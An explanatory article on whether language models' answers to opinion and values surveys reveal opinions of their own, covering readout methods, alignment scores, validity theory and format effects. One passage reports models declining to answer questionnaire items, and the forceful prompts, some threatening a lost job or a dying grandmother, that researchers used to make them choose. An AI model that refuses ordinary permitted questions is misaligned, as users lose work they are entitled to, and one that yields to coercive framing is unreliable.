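# Do survey matches reveal a language model's opinions or values?

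## How is a language model matched to a survey, and what is claimed from the match?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, one piece at a time, what comes next. Since about 2022, researchers have put questions from opinion polls and values surveys to such models and compared the answers with those of a human population, such as American adults or the people of Chile. This practice, survey matching, compares the two answer distributions. An answer distribution is the share of answers, or of probability, that falls on each option of a question.

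Researchers' conclusions from a close match vary in strength. Some conclude only that a model's output resembles one group's answers more than another's. Others write that the model represents that group's opinions, and a few that it has values of its own. The stronger conclusions depend on the model having a disposition, meaning a stable tendency to respond in a certain way across a range of situations. But a match could also result from how the researcher asked the question, or from what the model learned about poll results in training.

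Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. Given some text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks one, appends it and repeats the process. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Can you come", after which "home" is likely and "bananas" is not. After "Can you eat", the order reverses. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text (pretraining), which yields a base model. They then usually turn it into an assistant by training it further to follow instructions and give answers that human raters prefer. Both stages can affect survey answers. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes pretraining as the source of a statistical prior over human opinions, which the later stages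 push towards the opinions in the raters' data.

### From questionnaire to answer distribution

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) sets out the procedure that many later studies follow. The researcher starts with a survey whose human answers are public. Preferably the data include each person's answers, so that the researcher can calculate separate distributions for groups such as Democrats or people over 65. Pollsters have already chosen the topics and worked on the wording, and because they supply fixed options, the researcher doesn't have to interpret free text.

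Next, the researcher turns each question into a prompt, the text that the model receives. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) describe what they call the "de-facto standard". The prompt gives the question, lists the options on separate lines labelled A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:", so that the natural next token is a letter.

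Studies differ in how they get a distribution of answers from the model. The original method is the first-token readout. The researcher looks up the probabilities that the model assigns to "A", "B" and "C" as the next token, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the three probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the letters get 0.42, 0.12 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 goes to words that might open a sentence such as "I have no view on this". The rescaled distribution is 70/20/10, which leaves out the 0.40 assigned to those words.

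Repeated sampling is closer to what a pollster does. The researcher asks the model the same question many times and counts how often it gives each answer. A third method is to prompt the model to write the whole distribution as a percentage for each option. This also works with commercial models whose owners do not disclose token probabilities.

The three ways of getting a distribution from a model gave different results when Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) tested them with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told models how often the coin lands heads and asked for a simulated flip. The first-token probabilities were far from the stated bias, while written percentages and strings of 30 flips in a single reply were much closer.

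The readout also changed the results for opinions. Meister's group steered models towards particular groups of people and compared the models' answers with the human ones. They measured the error as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions (0 if they are identical, 1 if they do not overlap). GPT-4's first-token distributions had an average error of 0.550, which is worse than the 0.363 from spreading the answers evenly over all options. When GPT-4 wrote out percentages instead, its average error was 0.229.

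Repeated sampling also has problems. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to answer poll questions while imitating a described respondent, and repeated each call 50 times. The answer never changed for 57% of respondent-question pairs. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, the model returned 42 in 78% of calls. The pooled answers of 100 simulated respondents differed from the real poll results by 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for percentages.

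The readouts can even differ in their top answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) compared first-token and written distributions for three open models on the World Values Survey, an international study of beliefs and values. When the prompt named no country, the two distributions had the same top answer on only 56 to 68% of questions.

Written percentages don't look much like an opinion, since a person asked whether divorce is justifiable usually gives a single answer. Asking a model for percentages is more naturally read as asking it to forecast what people say, and the 2026 paper accordingly treats the written list as a model's "knowledge distribution" and the token probabilities as its "behavior distribution". *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between emulating respondents one at a time and estimating the totals, and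 its results suggest that training affects the two differently. The base version of the largest Olmo 3 model tested emulated Americans better than the tuned version did (an average error of 0.44 against 0.64), while the tuned version was better at estimating the totals (0.35 against 0.46). So for the tuned assistants that most people use, the method that comes closest to the human figures is also the one that least resembles giving an opinion.

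### The alignment score

The researcher then measures how close the two distributions are. Survey options often have an order, for example from "A great deal" to "Not at all", and Santurkar and colleagues wanted a measure that takes that order into account. If every human answers "A great deal", a model that always answers "A fair amount" is closer to the humans than one that always answers "Not at all", but total variation is the same for both models because it doesn't depend on the order of the options.

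Their choice was the Wasserstein distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth spread over numbered positions. The distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work is the amount moved times the number of positions it travels. With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score for one question is

alignment = 1 − (Wasserstein distance) / (N − 1)

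and the score for a survey is the average over its questions. A score of 1 means identical distributions. Refusals stay out of the calculation, and a final option such as "Neither" counts as the midpoint of the scale.

For example, a question has three ordered options, and humans answer 50/30/20 percent while the model answers 70/20/10. Turning the model's distribution into the human one requires moving 0.2 from the first option to the second, then 0.1 from the second to the third, so the distance is 0.3. Dividing this by the maximum distance of 2 gives 0.15, and subtracting that from 1 gives an alignment score of 0.85.

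A model that put exactly one third on every option would also be 0.3 away from these humans and score 0.85, so that score is less impressive than it sounds. A model that always chose the first option would score 0.65. Scores are compressed at the top of the scale, and two models with opposite faults (one too sure, the other indifferent) can tie. A score therefore means little without a comparison. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models tend to score best with whichever groups have the most evenly spread answers, so a ranking of groups isn't reliable on its own either.

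### The studies that started the practice

Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset, OpinionQA, from 15 polls in the American Trends Panel of the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. It contains 1,498 questions and the distribution of human answers for each of 60 demographic groups. They tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all of the GPT-3 generation, so the specific findings are dated. All 60 groups matched the US public better than any model did. For most models, the mismatch with the public was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Instructing a model to answer as a member of a particular group improved the match only modestly.

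The best-known finding was that base models aligned best with moderate and lower-income respondents, while OpenAI's models tuned on human feedback leaned towards liberal, educated and wealthier ones. The tuned model text-davinci-003 matched liberals (0.721) more closely than the very conservative (0.661), but the small base model ada matched those same liberals more closely still (0.798). Tuning had moved the model away from everybody, and furthest from conservatives. This was largely because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while real liberals disagree with each other more than that.

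Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, applied the method to international surveys. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They tested one early Anthropic model with the first-token readout. They measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and does not depend on the order of the options. Their scores are therefore on a different scale from OpinionQA's.

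With the questions as written, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but even there the gap could be large. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave "a strong economy" 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not bring the model's answers closer to those of speakers of those languages.

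Asking the model how someone from a named country would respond brought its answers closer to that country's survey results, but it could also replace one lopsided distribution with another that reflected a stereotype. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, the model by default assigned 0.8% probability to "morally unacceptable". When asked how a Russian would answer, it assigned 73.9%, though only about 31% of Russians chose that option.

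In the 2025 study, Liu and colleagues tested newer models in the same way. They compared percentages written by GPT-5 and seven other models with answers from 66 countries and regions on 144 World Values Survey questions. GPT-5 had the highest average alignment score, 0.862. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, scored 0.897 with the United States and 0.786 with Egypt, and was not especially close to China.

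### Auditing, simulating, attributing

Researchers put these scores to three uses, and the uses need quite different things to be true.

Survey matches can be used to audit whose answers a model's output resembles. A developer might want to know, for example, whether a change in training tilts the output towards one party. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) used OpinionQA as one of its checks when comparing a model trained on principles drawn up with public input with one trained on a standard set. It found no measurable difference in which US political ideologies the two models reflected relative to each other, though the public-input model was less representative of political groups in general. This kind of audit doesn't require a theory of what the model believes, but if the concern is what users will read, the resemblance must also hold outside the questionnaire.

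Simulation uses the model as a stand-in for people. Argyle and colleagues used the records of real participants in the American National Election Studies to write short first-person "backstories" that gave race, gender, age, ideology, party and other traits. They then had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how each person voted, and called the result a "silicon sample". Taking the backstories from a representative survey corrects for the fact that the people who write internet text are not a cross-section of voters. The model has to supply the link from a background to a vote, and its "algorithmic fidelity" is how accurately it does this.

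In the silicon sample, 39.1% voted for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the human sample; for Donald Trump in 2016, the figures were 43.2% and 47.7%. Agreement was strong in most subgroups. Among pure independents, however, simulated and reported votes matched only 53% of the time in 2020, little better than chance, so the agreement elsewhere evidently depended heavily on party labels.

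*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies with mixed results, and *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), which used GPT-5.4, reports samples that still "diverge meaningfully" from human ones. Even a perfect silicon sample would not be evidence of what the model itself thinks, because the method depends on one model answering convincingly as either a Republican or a Democrat on request.

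The third use, attribution, is the contested one. It takes the answers to show opinions or values that belong to the model. Santurkar and colleagues, who were among the pioneers, do not go this far. They write of "LM opinions" throughout, but say in a footnote that they "do not view LMs as having their own opinions". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which places 43 models on the same scale as US voters, legislators and judges, is similarly careful. It uses "LLM ideology" as "shorthand for these behavioral regularities", and the regularities hold for a model told to play a particular role.

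Other papers omit this caution. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) say they "empirically confirm" that models have "an intrinsic value system". They put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models, then mapped the models' answers and those of about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents onto ten basic values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. The models clustered tightly, and most were further from their nearest country than any two countries were from each other. The researchers conclude in a figure caption that models "have their own values".

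The paper treats the models' failure to match any human group as evidence that they have a character of their own. If they had landed on top of Canada on the map of survey answers, the natural interpretation would have been that they reflect Canadians. But we would also expect a tight cluster away from all human groups if tuned models tended to answer questionnaires in a certain way. The paper defines a model's values as a "latent and stable preference structure" that shows across diverse contexts, and a position on the map cannot by itself establish that.

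Some claims about a language model's values do not rest on surveys. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asks whether models are "merely parroting opinions" or have "coherent value systems that shape their decisions", and favours the second view. Its evidence comes from testing whether a model's choices across many scenarios are consistent with each other, which requires no comparison with a human population.

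## What would have to be true for a match to reveal an opinion or a value?

Psychologists use questionnaires to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety, prejudice or attachment to a church. Their theory of how to infer these attributes from people's answers also applies to a language model's answers. Under that theory, the inference requires much more than a match with other people's answers.

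### What psychologists ask of a test

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, define a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support reading a score as a measure of that attribute. Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Anyone who goes beyond reporting this correlation and says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to address rival explanations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Anxiety is the better explanation if the scores also correlate with other people's ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims.

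Survey matching starts from the same kind of bare fact. Correct arithmetic is enough to show that a model's answers are close to those of Canadians, but the claim that the model has Canadian values is one of several competing interpretations of that result.

Several kinds of evidence bear on an interpretation. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when researchers repeat it or vary it in ways that should not matter. Internal structure is whether answers to different questions relate to each other as the theory of the construct predicts. Convergent validity is agreement between different measures of the same or related constructs. Ecological validity is agreement between a test score and behaviour in realistic tasks. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treat ecological validity as the most important, because a test that doesn't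 match a model's behaviour is of little use for evaluating it.

A good result on one of these checks does not always mean that a test is valid. Cronbach and Meehl warn that high internal consistency can go with low validity. For example, scores on one reasoning test turned out to depend heavily on a habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the item was about. Cronbach and Meehl are also suspicious of too close a fit. Churchgoers should score higher than other people on a scale of attitudes to the church, but the two groups should overlap. A perfect separation would suggest that the scale measures attendance rather than attitudes.

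Their most relevant example is a set of "empathy" tests, in which a judge briefly observes someone and then predicts that person's answers to a questionnaire. A mathematical analysis showed that the scores depended on how the judge perceives people in general, so a high score was not evidence of insight into the particular person. Survey matching rewards a similar ability to predict how people fill in questionnaires.

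Forty years later, Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* combined the various types of validity into one concept. Messick argued that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test. Pew's questions may therefore measure Americans' opinions very well without measuring a model's at all. Messick's theory doesn't require that whatever is being scored have a mind, since a score may also describe a group, an institution or an object.

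Messick names two general threats to a test's validity. The test can be too narrow and miss important parts of the construct, or its scores can reflect unrelated things, such as response habits. Familiarity with the material is an example of the second threat. Some pupils do well on a reading test because they already know the passage. Similarly, the internet text used to train a model may include a famous poll question and its results.

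In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a simpler and stricter condition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. They argue that validation should focus on how the attribute produces the score, and much less on correlations with other attributes. For a language model, researchers would have to identify something inside it that amounts to, say, a view on immigration, and show that changes in it cause the answers to change. Cronbach and Meehl ask for less, because they hold that a construct can be adopted when it fits the evidence but never proved correct. Neither account lets a researcher infer an attribute from a match alone.

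### From a pattern to an attitude

How much evidence a researcher needs depends on what "opinion" means. In the weakest sense, an opinion is a pattern in the answers, such as choosing "agree" in 80 of 100 runs of the same prompt, which anyone can check by counting. In a stronger sense, it is a disposition. A model disposed to favour stricter gun laws would lean that way in a poll, in an essay and in advice to an undecided voter.

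In the strongest sense, an opinion or value is an attitude the model holds, which requires the model itself to evaluate something. In *The Potential and Challenges of Evaluating Attitudes, Opinions, and Values*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) adopt a social-science definition with three elements: an object of thought, acts of constructing and evaluating it, and an agent who performs them. They apply it to language models by treating the topic as the object, the model's internal processes as the evaluating acts, and the model as the agent. This doesn't show that the internal processes evaluate anything, because a model needs internal processes to produce the words "strongly agree" whether or not it evaluates the topic. They also suggest that a model may be "a superposition of perspectives", which is hard to reconcile with a single agent holding the attitude.

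A value is broader than an opinion. Ma and colleagues use a definition in which a group of agents evaluates many objects. Researchers who write about a single model's values usually replace the group with one model but still mean its evaluations of many objects. A claim about a model's values therefore needs evidence from many questions, while a claim about its opinion on one policy may not.

The inference from survey answers to an opinion or value of the model's own has five premises, and evidence could defeat each of them.

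1. The answers respond to the content of the question and not to its format. This is false of a model that keeps choosing option A when the researcher reorders the options, or that takes a side only because the prompt forbids it to decline.
2. The answers are stable. If the model changes sides when the researcher repeats the question, or rewords it without changing its meaning, there is no single answer to attribute.
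3. Answers to different questions cohere. A model that supports a policy under one description and opposes it under another has separate habits, not an outlook.
4. The answers do not merely report what others think. Signs of mere reporting would be that the model can recite the published results, or that the match gets worse on polls conducted after its training data ended.
5. The answers predict conduct. If a model endorses equal treatment on a questionnaire and then writes weaker reference letters for women, the questionnaire has not measured a disposition to treat people equally.

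A claim about a pattern under one prompt needs none of the five conditions. A claim about a disposition needs evidence on format, stability and conduct, and a claim about a value also needs evidence of coherence. The reporting condition matters because a stable disposition can be misidentified. For example, a model that reliably forecasts polls has a stable disposition to forecast, which someone could mistake for support for gun control.

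Even if all five premises held, they would show more firmly that the model has a disposition than that it holds an attitude. That would satisfy someone who thinks an attitude is just a coherent disposition of this kind, but not someone who thinks it requires an agent that cares about the matter, and no survey can settle that disagreement.

### A coin, a lookup table and a firm view

None of the five premises mentions a match with human answers, and a simple example shows how little a match has to do with them. Suppose a question has only two options, yes and no, and 60% of people answer yes. The alignment score is then 1 minus the gap between the human and model shares of yes answers.

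| Respondent | Share of yes answers | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|
| A lookup table of the poll result | 60% | 1.0 |
| A fair coin | 50% | 0.9 |
| Someone who always says yes | 100% | 0.6 |
| Someone who always says no | 0% | 0.4 |

A match is neither sufficient nor necessary for having an opinion. The lookup table has a perfect score but no opinion. The respondent who always says yes has a firm opinion that most people share, yet scores far below the coin.

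Almost any firm view lowers the score. On a two-option question, a respondent who always gives the same answer scores the share of people who give that answer, and beats the coin only if that share is above 75%. If we score the people in the poll one at a time, and assume that each would always repeat the same answer, their average score is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so on average they match their own population much less well than a coin does.

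This isn't a flaw in the score if the aim is to find out whether a model's output reflects the range of views in a country. It becomes a problem when a researcher concludes from a low score that the model lacks human-like opinions, or from a high score that it has them. For instance, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 would have lost alignment with every group whether tuning had given it firm views or had only made it overconfident about the letter of one answer option.

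It is unresolved whether a model is being compared with a population or with one person. The alignment score treats the model as a population whose members disagree, but an opinion belongs to an individual. Concluding from a high score that the model holds an opinion means treating it as many people when scoring it and as one person when interpreting the score.

The choice also affects which statistical tools make sense. Jung and colleagues, like most researchers who give psychological tests to models, treat each model as an individual. They therefore leave out factor analysis, which looks for questions whose answers rise and fall together across people, and Cronbach's alpha, an index of internal consistency. Both are standard tools, but they require a sample of people who differ, which a single model doesn't provide. Some researchers have created such a sample by giving a model random persona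 descriptions, but Jung and colleagues point out that the results may then depend on the personas.

If a model answers yes in 60 of 100 runs, we could read the result as a division of opinion within a population or as a sign of inconsistency in an individual. The population reading can be tested, because each run should then resemble one member, and a run that gives a conservative answer to one question should tend to give a conservative answer to the next. Matching a poll's toplines, its published overall percentages, can't show this because toplines don't show how one person's answers are related.

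### People change their answers too

The best reply is that human respondents would also fail the stability test. *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) used interviews that asked the same Americans the same policy questions about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side both times, when 10 would have done so by chance. Converse proposed that some people have an opinion that never changes and the rest answer as if flipping a coin. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power, this model fitted the data almost perfectly, and less than a fifth of the electorate had a real opinion.

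Achen, in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), instead attributed nearly all of the inconsistency to vague questions. Zaller and Feldman, in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), rejected both explanations. They argued that most people have reasons for both sides of most issues and answer from whichever reasons come to mind when asked.

Their theory also explains why context matters so much. In a Cold War experiment they cite, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73% among those who had first answered a question about letting American reporters into Russia. For an earlier paper, *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1987), interviewers asked people what was going through their minds. Over two interviews about a month apart, around two-thirds gave at least one reason on each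 side of an issue.

The newest evidence suggests that better questions won't eliminate unstable answers. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people a two-option question and then repeated it, usually in the same survey after a few distracting questions. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer, compared with the 50% expected if everyone had flipped a coin. Improving the wording made no clear difference, and they attribute much of the instability to randomness in how people respond.

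It would be unfair to demand perfect stability from a model, so we should compare it with people who face the same variations. Jung and colleagues collected data for this comparison by giving 150 Americans both the original and the reworded versions of their test items.

But the human evidence helps the case for model opinions less than it first appears to. Converse did not credit the coin-flippers with opinions and concluded that analysts should set them aside. He found that people who had raised an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview gave much steadier answers about it. Zaller and Feldman go further and argue that most survey answers do not reflect "true attitudes". Johnson (2026) argues similarly in *Measuring the Machine* that a language model contains no fixed answer, because the prompt helps to produce it, and that researchers should study distributions of answers instead of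 single answers. If both accounts are right, people and models are more alike, but only because people's survey answers reveal less about their attitudes than the comparison assumed.

The rate at which people change their answers also makes close matches look less like evidence of an opinion. If a model matches the 60/40 question perfectly because each run answers yes with probability 0.6, two runs will give different answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), about twice the rate that Jenke and King found in people. A single respondent who changed answers at the human rate would give the preferred answer about 87% of the time and score at most 0.73. So on a question that divides the public, repeated runs of a model cannot both match the poll closely and be as consistent as an average person.

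The reply also concerns only stability. The fact that people waver is no reason to think a model is doing something other than predicting what they will say.

### Judging answers that have no answer key

If neither the truth nor a human match can serve as the standard, researchers need another one. Economists who estimate the value of clean rivers or wildlife have had this problem for decades, because nobody buys these things in a market. In stated-preference surveys, they ask people how they would vote on a policy at a given cost, but they have no true price to compare the answers with. In *Validity Without Ground Truth*, Alexander and Kling (2026) propose using these economists' methods on language models, and call matching human answers "a weak substitute" for a correct answer.

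Economists test stated values mainly by working out in advance what should change an answer and what should not. Fewer people should vote for a policy as its cost rises. People should be willing to pay at least as much for a whole improvement as for part of it, and richer households should be willing to pay more. Economists call agreement with these predictions theoretical validity. They also check whether different ways of asking produce the same value, whether people give similar answers when asked again, whether the format gives them a reason to answer honestly, and whether they believe the survey matters. Where they can, economists compare stated values with real payments.

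Alexander and Kling gave six models a published survey on water quality in three American river basins. They told each model that it was advising a household with a stated income, and asked it to vote yes or no at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. The models cast 16,200 votes in the full design. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes all 600 times, even when a household earning $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year for five years. At $3,000, the share of yes votes fell to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 8% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and both models passed every test of theoretical validity that could be scored.

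Still, the values implied by these two models' votes were on average about four and six times those of the people in the original survey. A study that only measured the match would have given the models low scores without showing that their answers were orderly. The test of convergent validity exposed a different weakness in Haiku. It had voted yes every time the tax was $3,000, but when asked for the highest acceptable tax, it gave median figures between $575 and $1,650.

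The approach tests coherence well, but it can't show whose preferences the answers express. A model could pass by applying a learned rule of thumb, such as a fixed share of income with a discount for distance, and one trained on the economics literature may have learned which answers pass. The models were also acting as advisers. This makes failures easier to judge, since an adviser who recommends paying less for strictly more has made a mistake, but good advice to a household is not the adviser's own preference. Because a model never pays, the tests also can't show whether its stated values match its actions.

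Even the flat demand curves have more than one explanation. Alexander and Kling always listed No before Yes in the prompt. They note that when a model votes yes at almost any price, a bias towards the word "Yes" or towards the second option could explain the whole result.

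## How much of the match comes from the format of the question?

A multiple-choice question has features unrelated to its topic, such as the order of the options, their labels, and whether the instructions let the respondent decline to answer. If a model's answers change with these features, part of any match with a human group comes from the researcher's choice of format. The best-known studies of this problem used models from 2024 or earlier, so their figures need to be checked against newer results.

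### The letter A

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues asked 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, 25 multiple-choice questions from the 2019 American Community Survey. The US Census Bureau runs this survey every year to collect facts about people, such as their sex, schooling, health insurance and income. The researchers used the first-token readout and compared the results with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

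They began with entropy, which measures how evenly answers are spread across the options. On their scale, 0 means that one option gets every answer and 1 means an even split. The entropy of human answers varied widely between questions. Americans divide almost evenly between male and female, for example, but most answer no to a question about giving birth in the past year. Each model's entropy was much the same whatever the question, and larger models tended to have higher entropy. This suggested that something other than the content of the questions was driving the models' answers.

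Much of it was A-bias, a tendency to choose whichever option has the letter A. To measure it, the researchers put each question to a model with the options in every possible order (or a large sample of orders for long lists), while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. Each answer then appears equally often beside each letter, so a model that responds only to content should pick every letter equally often. For a question with k options,

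A-bias = (average probability of choosing A) − 1/k

A model that picks A 60% of the time on four-option questions has an A-bias of 0.35. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. Tuning models to follow instructions did not reduce it.

In a further experiment on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters separately from the positions, and the letter usually affected the answer more than the position did. They suspected that models often chose "A" because so many English sentences begin with it. When they relabelled option B as "I", another common first word, small models tended to choose "I". Using labels with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, somewhat reduced the bias toward particular letters, but the bias toward particular positions grew.

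Survey researchers deal with order effects by averaging over different orders, and Dominguez-Olmedo's group did the same. After this adjustment, base models of every size split their answers almost evenly on every question. Tuned models varied more, but only the largest clearly moved towards the census. GPT-4 came closest to the human figures, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

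The census questions, however, are a poor test of opinions. A model has no sex or health insurance, and the prompt did not describe the person in question, so an even split between male and female is a sensible response. The researchers also ran the analysis on opinion surveys, which are a better test. They used about 1,500 questions from the American Trends Panel and about 2,300 from international surveys, and included only models with public weights. Again, every model's answers were closer to an even split than to those of any American group or any country.

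### How an even split comes to represent somebody

An even split can look like a point of view because some groups are themselves evenly split. Suppose a model answers a yes/no question 50/50. Dominguez-Olmedo's group measured distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which multiplies each of the model's shares by the logarithm of its ratio to the group's share and adds up the results. It is 0 for identical distributions. For a group that splits 55/45, the divergence is

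0.5 × ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.005

For a group that splits 85/15, the same calculation gives 0.337. The model seems to represent the 55/45 group far better, though it has no view on the question. It is also exactly as close to a 45/55 group as to the 55/45 group, even though their majorities take opposite sides. The artefact is not specific to this measure, since the OpinionQA alignment score would be 0.95 for the 55/45 group and 0.65 for the 85/15 group.

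Over a whole survey, a model like this matches a group more closely the more evenly the group's answers are spread. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in each survey they examined, and it offers a simple explanation for some of the original OpinionQA results. Within income, ideology and religion, base models best matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic respondents, who also had the most evenly spread answers. The models matched people over 65 and widowed people badly, and these groups had the least evenly spread answers in their categories.

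Training data may still influence which groups a model resembles. Before the adjustment for order, three tuned Llama models, which had used the most pretraining compute of those tested, did not follow the pattern. But before attributing a ranking of groups to the training data, a researcher has to show that it differs from the ranking random answers would produce.

### Making the model choose

Many questionnaires have no option for a respondent who doesn't want to take a side. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined one of them, the Political Compass Test. This online questionnaire presents 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned", and offers four answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. It then places the respondent on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from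 libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, 10 used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

Röttger's group first gave the test to ten models without any such instruction. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth, a version of GPT-3.5, gave only one. The three Llama 2 models gave valid answers between 6.5% and 45.2% of the time, and a Mistral model had the highest rate, at 75.8%. The researchers read 100 of the invalid answers. In 95 of them the model said it could not express an opinion, in 63 it gave arguments for both sides, and only 6 were flat refusals.

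They next tried four increasingly forceful instructions. The mildest was "Only answer with the label", and the strongest included a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother would die. GPT-4 gave almost no valid answers under any of them, while GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 80.6% of the time. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences.

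One defence of forced choice is that it reveals a lean that a model's neutrality training would otherwise hide. In one of the 12 papers, Ghafouri and colleagues said that their prompt gave the model "the freedom to manifest its inherent biases". If so, different ways of forcing an answer should reveal the same lean. Röttger's group tested this on GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model with ten near-identical versions of the opening question, such as "What is your view" in place of "What is your opinion".

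Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten versions, which gives the defence some support, but their positions within it moved a long way. GPT-3.5 went from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4), where negative numbers mean left and libertarian. That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5's answers contradicted each other across versions on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral's did on 14.

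In the last experiment, the researchers removed the answer options and asked the same two models for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the proposition. They still told the models to take a clear stance. Another model classified the texts as agreeing or disagreeing, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly. On 19 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition changed from disagreement to agreement.

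If changing the format had only added noise, some propositions should have moved from disagreement to agreement. The one-way pattern suggests either that the multiple-choice format encourages agreement or that the writing task encourages disagreement, but the experiment doesn't show which. When the model wrote about the same propositions, it reversed about a third of the positions that a questionnaire would have recorded as its own.

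These models were from 2023, but *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) still finds a gap between formats. It tested ten models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on ten political topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. For the seven models with public weights, multiple-choice and free-text scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of matched cases. The format doesn't account for all of the disagreement, because some of the paired prompts also set different tasks.

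Some models also still decline to answer. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues added a short description of the user to ordinary election-survey questions, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts, even after retries. Most of the models with public weights almost never declined. Comparing Gemini with these models on the questions it did answer would therefore use a selected set of questions.

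### The first token and the written answer

The first-token readout avoids the problem of refusals by ignoring them. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, checked how often the letter with the highest probability matched the answer the model went on to write. They used 414 questions from OpinionQA and six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, and shuffled the options ten times for each question. To read the written replies, they trained a classifier that was right in 99% of test cases.

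The two readouts gave different answers 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% of the time for the largest. Refusals explained much of the disagreement, since the smallest model declined about half of the questions in writing, but considerable disagreement remained when refusals were excluded. Stricter instructions, such as telling the model to start with a single letter, usually reduced the disagreement but did not eliminate it.

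Wang's group tested a prompt from the OpinionQA study that illustrates the format with a dummy question ending in "Answer: C". With this prompt, the first-token readout for the largest Llama 2 model selected C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt simply told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. A researcher who looked only at the token probabilities would have recorded the example's letter as the model's opinion on most of the survey.

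In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less when the options were reordered. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage under a wider range of prompt changes. In the one model whose first token usually agreed with its text, the two readouts were about equally robust. So some of the instability in early survey matching came from the readout, not from the models' answers. Newer work that uses token probabilities, such as the 2026 comparison by Liu and colleagues, still has this problem.

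### Do models share people's response habits?

The format of a question also affects people's answers. People tend to agree with statements regardless of content (acquiescence), and they favour early options on paper and late ones when an interviewer reads the list aloud. If models showed the same tendencies, a defender of survey matching could treat format effects as part of imitating respondents faithfully.

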